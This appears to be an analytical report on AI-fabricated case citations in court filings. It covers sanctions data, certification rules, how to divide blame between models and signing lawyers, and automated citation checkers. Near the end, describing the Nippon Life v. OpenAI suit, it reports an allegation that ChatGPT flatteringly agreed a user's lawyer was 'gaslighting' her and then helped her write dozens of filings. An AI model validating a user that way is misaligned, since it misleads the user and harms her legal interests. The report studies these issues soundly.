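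The typical person caught seems less likely to be fined than before. Langham counts 97 monetary sanctions among the 524 American cases from 2025, or 19%, and 58 among the 668 from the first seven months of 2026, or 9%. Disciplinary referrals fell from 11% to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases were still awaiting a decision on penalties, so the final figures will be higher, but "tougher courts" describes the best-known cases much better than the average one. The low share of fines is also evidence that judges had not stopped writing about minor incidents by July, since that should have raised the share.

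The expected fine for a flawed brief is small. Vaquill found a monetary amount in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers (27%), and the median was $3,000. Suppose one flawed brief in ten ends up on the list. A lawyer who files one then faces an expected cost of about 0.1 × 0.27 × $3,000, or $81, which is probably less than the value of the hour and a half it takes to confirm that a brief's cases exist. Because this estimate uses the median, it doesn't reflect the few very large awards. It also excludes suspensions, which can cost far more than any fine. Even so, Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention.

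A fine can deter only someone who thinks about the risk, and lawyers who believe the cases they cite are real have no reason to expect a penalty. Courts also tie the heaviest sanctions to what lawyers do after someone catches the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 sanction for invented citations. *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) notes that the sanction was also for evasive answers. The court said that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received less. That usefully encourages lawyers to confess promptly, but gives them a weaker reason to check their citations.

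Courts mostly give self-represented litigants warnings, which do not always work. A federal court in New Mexico warned the plaintiff in *Lowrey v. City of Rio Rancho* in November 2025 and again in May 2026.

Penalties may have prevented some cases even though cases multiplied as penalties grew, because use of AI was growing too. The decline in cases in 2026 could be due to penalties, better software, or both, since it followed a cluster of severe orders in March and a year of software improvements.

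### Certification rules

Some courts have tried to prevent fabricated citations by requiring filers to check their authorities. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rules so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI but declined to adopt one. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on only the sanctioned firm.

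Florida's wording covers every authority, however the lawyer found it, so unlike some firm policies it doesn't depend on someone admitting to AI use. But federal lawyers already certify their legal arguments under Rule 11 each time they sign a filing, and many have signed without opening the cases they cited. A court also can't tell from a signature how the person checked. In one Indiana case on Charlotin's list, a self-represented plaintiff got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained more hallucinations.

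The new rules are too recent to explain much of the decline. Florida's rule came near the end of the second quarter, after the count had started to fall, and it applies only in that state.

### What usage data would add

The number of cases on the list is the product of four quantities: how many filings people draft with AI, how often a false citation remains in one, how often someone catches it and a judge writes about it, and how often Charlotin finds the decision. The count fell by 19% from the first quarter to the third, and a 19% drop in any one of the four alone would produce that decline.

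If use was still growing, the product of the other three quantities fell by more than the case count did. For example, if AI-drafted filings increased by 30% over those six months, that product must have fallen by 37%. But without knowing how many filings people draft with AI, we cannot tell whether the error rate fell by a little or a lot, or whether courts just reported fewer errors.

Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), an opinion piece, argues for mandatory reporting of AI-related sanctions. Such reporting would improve the record of penalties but still leave out sound filings.

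Comparing countries would also help separate the two explanations, because the same models are available in many countries while each court sets its own penalties. American cases made up about 70% of Charlotin's list at the end of May 2026 and about 66% of the cases he added from then until October. If American fines had caused a fall in cases, the American share should have dropped more. The difference is small and his coverage varies by country, so this only slightly favours a cause that crosses borders, such as better models.

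Florida's new rule allows a cleaner comparison. Researchers could sort the state's cases by filing date instead of decision date, then compare the months before and after the rule with the same months in states that made no change. If invented cases fell only in Florida, the rule would explain the drop, but if they fell equally everywhere, better models would be the more likely cause.

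## The model's invention and the missing check as joint causes

Better models and more careful lawyers should both reduce the number of fabricated citations in court, because a typical incident needs a model that invents a case and people who file it without checking.

We can test whether something was a cause by imagining the same events without it. If ChatGPT had returned no cases on Steven Schwartz's bankruptcy question, there would have been no *Varghese* to file, and it would not have mattered that Peter LoDuca read only for flow and grammar. If ChatGPT had still invented *Varghese* but LoDuca had looked it up, he would have failed to find it and could have removed it before it reached court.

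The false citations in Butler Snow's motions also had both causes. Matthew Reeves took five citations from ChatGPT and added them to a colleague's drafts. They would have done no harm if the cases had been real, or if the colleague had looked them up before he signed.

Verification has to cover what a cited case says as well as whether it exists, as the false quotations from real cases in *Farris* showed. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters on Charlotin's list in mid-October 2026 involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. Confirming that the cases exist would not have caught those errors.

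A few incidents may not have had both causes. If the lawyer in *State v. Smith* was right that AI had nothing to do with the two non-existent cases she cited, the error was human and went uncaught because no one checked the citations.

### Why shares of blame can add up to more than 100%

The philosopher J. L. Mackie analysed causes of this kind in a 1965 article, *Causes and Conditions*, using the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit could not have burned the house down alone, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. It wasn't necessary for a fire either, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. But it was an essential part of one set of conditions that together were enough. Mackie called this an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set that is itself *unnecessary* but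 *sufficient*.

A model's invention of a case fits Mackie's definition of a cause. The invention is insufficient on its own because a lawyer may delete the invented case. It is a necessary part of a set that also includes a request for authority, a missing check and a filing. The set is unnecessary because a person can make up a case without AI. The missing check fits the definition in the same way, so both are causes under it, with no ranking between them.

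In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published a similar model for disease. He drew each sufficient cause as a pie and its components as slices. The disease occurs when a pie is complete, and removing any slice prevents every case that depends on that pie. A standard example is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that causes brain damage in children who eat ordinary amounts of phenylalanine, which is found in most protein. A special diet from birth prevents most of the damage. The damage is due entirely to the genes and also almost entirely to the diet.

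Suppose 1,000 briefs contain invented cases that nobody checked. A model invented the case in 970 of them, and a person did in the other 30. Models that never invented cases would have prevented 97% of these filings, and lawyers who always checked would have prevented 100%. These shares add up to 197% because 970 of the filings could have been prevented either way and are counted twice. Someone who assigns 60% of the blame to the models and 40% to the lawyers is assuming that each filing had only one of these causes.

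Total responsibility grows with the number of people involved. Five lawyers signed the brief in *Lexos*, and any one of them could have caught the eight errors that Sandeep Seth traced to ChatGPT. By this reckoning, the five lawyers and the model were each 100% responsible for the outcome, for a total of 600%.

The simple counterfactual test can miss causes that are duplicated. Trent Copeland used three AI tools for his outline in *Lacey*. If two of them each supplied an invented case, removing either tool would still have left a bad brief, so neither tool passes the test. Mackie's account handles this better because each tool was a necessary part of its own set of conditions sufficient to produce a bad brief.

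Courts divide money between the people they penalise, as the Oregon court did in *Couvrette*. Those shares have to add up to 100% because they split a single bill, but the contributions of joint causes don't have to.

### A brief with 20 citations

The two factors can be put into a calculation. Let r be the share of a model's citations that are fabricated, and s the share of those that a check catches. If errors are independent, the chance that a brief with 20 citations reaches the court with at least one fabricated citation is

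1 − (1 − r × (1 − s))²⁰

The table uses two rates that Liu and colleagues measured for free versions of ChatGPT. The 95% is an assumption.

| Share of citations fabricated | No check | Check that catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 74% | 6% |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o release) | 22% | 1% |

Switching to the better model lowers the risk by 52 percentage points if nobody checks, but by only 5 points if everybody does. Adding the check lowers the risk by 68 points with the worse model and by 21 with the better one. The model's contribution therefore depends on how much an office checks, and no single figure is right for all of them.

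In this example, checking citations helps more than switching to the better model, but that depends on how good the check is. A check that caught 81% of fabricated citations would help only as much as the switch. The newest models could also change the comparison. Claude Fable 5.1's fabrication rate on Thai statutes was probably below 0.05%. At 0.05%, only 1% of unchecked briefs would contain a fabricated citation, though American case law is probably harder for the model than Thai statutes.

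The assumption that errors are independent is convenient but almost certainly wrong. Eight of the nine cases in Morgan & Morgan's motions did not exist. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 6.57%, the chance of at least eight in nine would be about three in a billion. The firm's tool may have made errors more often than GPT-5.1, but errors probably also cluster, because a model may invent several cases when a question has no good authority.

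Suppose the average stays at 6.57%, but all the errors fall in one draft out of five, where each citation has a 33% chance of being fabricated. Only 20% of unchecked briefs then contain a fabricated citation, compared with 74% when errors are independent. The 95% check reduces this to 5.6%, hardly better than the 6.4% with independent errors, because each bad draft averages six or seven fabrications that the checker could miss.

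Clustering makes spot checks much more useful. If lawyers look up four of a brief's 20 citations and check the rest only after finding a fake, 51% of all briefs still reach the court with a fabricated citation when errors are independent, but only 4% do when errors cluster as above.

Missed checks can cluster too. Suppose one draft in five contains a fabricated citation, and lawyers fully verify 95% of briefs but never open the sources in the other 5%. If the unchecked briefs are a random selection, one brief in 100 reaches the court with a fabricated citation. If every unchecked brief contains a fabricated citation, five in 100 do. That overlap is plausible, since a lawyer with a hard question and little time may both press a chatbot for authority and skip the check.

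### What people do when they have the tools

The calculation treats checking as fixed, but using an AI tool may change how carefully people check. Experiments that randomly assign people to use AI can test this, although the main legal experiments measured the quality of the work more than how carefully people checked it.

In a recent trial, law students used AI to synthesise legal materials, apply rules and revise their analysis. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, discusses the results in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Students who used AI early did better later, even without it, so using AI does not always weaken a person's judgment. Schwarcz also sees risks in using it to revise finished analysis.

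His earlier trial is more relevant to fabrication. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025), 127 students at two American law schools completed six realistic assignments. Each student did two without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a legal research tool with retrieval (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). The researchers randomly matched tools to tasks.

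Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, compared with 3 in work done with Vincent and 4 in work done without AI. If every student finished, each condition produced 254 assignments, so even the o1-preview work contained only about four hallucinations per 100 assignments.

vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), from the company that sells Vincent, advertises that its tool hallucinated even less than humans. That claim rests on a difference of one. The gap between o1-preview and unaided work is also less certain than it looks, since an even split would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. The abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* says only that students with Vincent produced roughly as many hallucinations as students without AI, which is a fair reading of 3 and 4.

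The trial varied the tool while keeping the same students across all three conditions. Its results suggest that the model makes a difference. But the trial didn't randomise checking, so it can't show how much fabrication a compulsory check would have removed.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that both AI tools also improved the quality of work on four of the six assignments, mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. David Cooper, the local counsel in *Lexos*, checked only citations that looked wrong, and polished work gives a reader like him fewer reasons to check.

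The time AI saves makes lack of time less of an excuse for skipping the check. LawNext reports that o1-preview cut the time needed by 12% to 28% on five of the six assignments, which would save about one to three hours on a ten-hour brief. Looking up 20 case names takes about 20 minutes. Opening all 20 sources would take over three hours, more than the whole saving, though a lawyer working without AI would have read most of them anyway. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), an older trial with GPT-4, also found large gains in speed, but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality.

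Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice automation bias. In a recent legal example, State Farm's outside lawyers admitted that non-existent authorities appeared in eight court filings. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* recounts that the lawyer who used the AI platform believed it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. The platform did not check them. She may have been willing to check the citations but thought the software had already done so.

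Better tools can make people check less carefully. In a 2022 experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with AI advice of varying quality. Those with the better AI spent less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. Over-reliance on automated advice predates language models. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed problems that it did not report, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments showed it was wrong.

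If lawyers behave like the recruiters, part of the benefit of a better model will disappear. With a fabrication rate of 6.57% and a check that catches 95% of fabrications, about 6% of 20-citation briefs still contain a fabricated citation. If the rate falls to 1.23% but the lawyer checks less carefully and catches only 70%, about 7% do. The 70% is an illustration, because nobody has measured how much less carefully lawyers check when the model improves.

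### Checking by machine

Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues tested an agent on planted errors. It searches both the web and legal databases, and after each step it updates a written record of which citations are correct, false or unresolved.

The researchers scored it in three ways:

- Recall is the share of the errors that the agent found.
- Precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.
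- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a low score on either one lowers the result.

With GPT-5, recall was 84.4% and precision was 40.8%, which gives an F1 of 55.0%. Another test used Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running Opus 4.8.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
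| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Recall on non-existent cases | 100% | 93.5% |
| Recall on mismatched names | 100% | 83.8% |
| Recall on false quotations | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Recall on misstated holdings | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Recall on wrong pages | 52.8% | 3.6% |

For every 100 errors, the GPT-5 agent would find 84 and raise about 120 false alarms, while Claude Code would find 63 and raise about 20. Claude Code has the better F1 score, but a lawyer who would rather look up a hundred real cases than file one false citation should prefer GPT-5.

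The perfect score on non-existent cases is less impressive than it looks because Liu and colleagues created those errors with reporters that do not exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. Models usually place invented cases in real reporters, as ChatGPT did with *Varghese*. The mismatched names are closer to what models invent, because each one pairs a name with the location of a different case, and GPT-5 found all of those too.

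Many false alarms come from gaps in free databases. The test included 132 real citations missing from CourtListener. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash called 66% of them false, compared with 25% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Code. When GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College* by its Westlaw number, it searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the case, and correctly accepted the citation as real.

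Long documents will be harder. Half of the excerpts contained no more than two citations, yet GPT-5 ran out of its 30 permitted steps on 29.5% of them.

A cheaper method is to compare the model's answer with a second model's. In Demir's test, where the correct holding was sometimes missing, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong holding on 18.4% of the items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a small decision model chose the same one, this fell to 9.4%. The share of items sent to a person even though the correct holding was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Avoiding each wrong holding therefore required about one unnecessary lookup, which is a worthwhile tradeoff in legal work.

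Machine checking helps most if people keep checking too. Suppose a lawyer catches 95% of fabricated cases and software independently catches 93.5%, which is Claude Code's recall on non-existent cases. Together they catch 99.7%. If the lawyer stops checking because the software exists, the total falls to 93.5%, slightly less than what the lawyer caught alone.

These tools also make the two causes harder to separate. If OpenAI added a citation check to ChatGPT, a later fabrication might get through because of a fault in that check, and the failure to catch it would be the developer's as well as the lawyer's. Liu and colleagues recommend building verification into free models.

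### Which cause is primary

When two causes are both necessary, calling one of them primary requires some further test. Several are in use, and they do not agree.

A statistician might look for whatever differs between incidents and non-incidents, so the answer depends on which cases are compared. Among lawyers who use the same model, much of the difference will be in who checked, though luck and the difficulty of the question also matter. Between 2015 and 2025, the biggest change was the arrival of the models. Among offices that never check, the main difference could be which model they bought. Similarly, genes explain who becomes ill with phenylketonuria where everyone eats an ordinary diet, but diet explains who becomes ill among children who all have the disorder.

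People also tend to treat whatever was abnormal as the cause, a habit H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described in *Causation in the Law* (1959). People don't blame oxygen for an ordinary fire, but they would blame it for a fire in a factory that has to keep oxygen out. Filing an unread case is abnormal under the profession's rules, which points to the signer. A tool that makes up cases is also abnormal compared with research tools before 2022, and that points to the developer. If lawyers were already routinely filing citations they hadn't read, the argument for blaming the developer is stronger, because that habit was normal in practice even though it broke the rules.

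Economists of law prefer to ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, an idea Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). For invented cases, this is probably the developer. If lawyers filed a million AI-assisted briefs a year with 20 citations each, looking up the names by hand at one minute each would take about 333,000 hours. A developer could have software look them up automatically and mark any it could not confirm, rather than withhold them, since some may be real cases missing from the database. Courts could also screen papers when they are filed, as Liu and colleagues suggest.

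The easiest remedy for misrepresented authority is for the lawyer to read the decision, which is already part of the job. Demir also thinks the lawyer or firm, not the vendor, should decide how cautious a tool needs to be, because the stakes differ from one matter to another.

Finally, one can ask who had a duty to prevent the error. Court rules give a clear answer, which is the person who signed.

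| Test for the primary cause | Party it points to |
|---|---|
| What differs among users of the same model | Whoever failed to check |
| What changed after 2022 | Developers |
| What was abnormal under professional rules | The signer |
| What was abnormal for a research tool | Developers |
| Who could prevent invented cases most cheaply | Developers, or courts that screen filings |
| Who could prevent misrepresented authority most cheaply | The signer |
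| Who had the duty to check | The signer |

Much of the disagreement about blame comes from people using different tests without saying so. A judge deciding on a penalty needs to know who broke a duty. A developer or legislator trying to prevent future cases needs to know which change would prevent the most cases for the least money. These questions can have different answers for the same brief, and both answers can be right.

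### Why courts hold the signer responsible

Judges give several reasons for starting with the signature. One is the certification under Rule 11. Castel wrote in *Mata*, in a passage Hicks quotes, that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Another is the signer's duty to be honest with the court. UIC Law Library quotes a court that required lawyers to confirm that AI-supplied cases exist and that the brief describes them fairly, because the "duty of candor towards this tribunal demands no less."

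There is also a practical reason. The signer is the last person who can remove a false citation before it takes up other people's time. If the signer does not check, the checking passes to opponents, clerks and judges, who did not choose the tool and cannot ask the model for a better answer.

A judge can sanction a lawyer without deciding whether the model also caused the error, so a sanctions order can establish who broke a duty and leave most of the causal question open.

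Some courts address the firm's practices as well as the individual lawyer's conduct. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026), Judge Stacey Neumann in Maine ordered a lawyer who had filed unchecked AI citations to take a course and to create "clear procedures" at her firm in May 2026. The second requirement treats the firm's missing check as something to repair. Courts can also hold supervisors responsible. Calvert writes that when T. Michael Morgan asked to appear in a later case, the judge was troubled by his sanction in Wyoming over motions he had not seen before they were filed.

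New rules are likely to leave the duty to check citations with the people who file them. Demir notes a Texas proposal to have signers state that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, and a California proposal to require lawyers to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate.

### Suits against developers

Vendors are usually absent when courts impose these penalties. *When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) uses *Farris* as its example. Steven Howe lost his fee and his client lost his lawyer. Thomson Reuters, which had marketed CoCounsel as reliable, was not part of any proceeding. The article proposes an "Architectural Defect Doctrine" to apply product liability, the law on harm from defective products, to legal AI. Its criticism of the imbalance is fair, but a judge deciding whether to penalise a lawyer isn't ruling on the product, so the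 vendor's absence doesn't show whether the product was defective.

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in federal court in Chicago in March 2026, comes closer to putting the developer on trial. According to the complaint (Nippon Life, 2026), Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with the insurer and given up the right to sue over it again. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she could not. According to the allegations described in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), she gave her lawyer's letters to ChatGPT and asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her. It allegedly agreed that he had, and she dismissed her lawyers and used it to write more than 60 filings.

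One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, a case the insurer says does not exist. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* reports a demand for $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order to stop OpenAI from giving legal assistance in Illinois.

The invented case is a small part of the suit. Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, practising law without a licence and assisting an abuse of the courts. Most of the complaint would stand even if *Carr* had been real. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* also argues that the underlying failure was in the design, not the hallucination. A ruling for Nippon Life would therefore not establish that developers are liable whenever their models make up a case.

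OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill, and that users agree not to treat its answers as professional advice. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company also says that Dela Torre's arguments were her own actions, for the judges in her cases to assess. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that the insurer should direct its complaint at people who misuse the chatbot. Nippon Life answers that OpenAI is responsible for its tool under product liability law.

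OpenAI's argument is incomplete as an account of cause, because Dela Torre's decision to file was necessary for the harm, but ChatGPT's contribution could also have been necessary. The argument is stronger as a legal defence, because the insurer has to prove more than a causal link. Kalish reports that OpenAI denies that ChatGPT can have the knowledge and intent that some of the claims require. The insurer replies that the relevant intent belongs to OpenAI, through the way it trained the model.

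The complaint also notes that OpenAI changed its terms on October 29, 2025, to prohibit the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Like the law firm policies, this ban relies on each user to obey it. It may help OpenAI in court, but it does not stop the model from inventing a case when a user ignores the terms.

The case was still pending on October 9, 2026. A suit by someone in the position of Howe's client would test liability for false citations more directly. Farris did not choose the software or sign the brief, but he suffered the delay.
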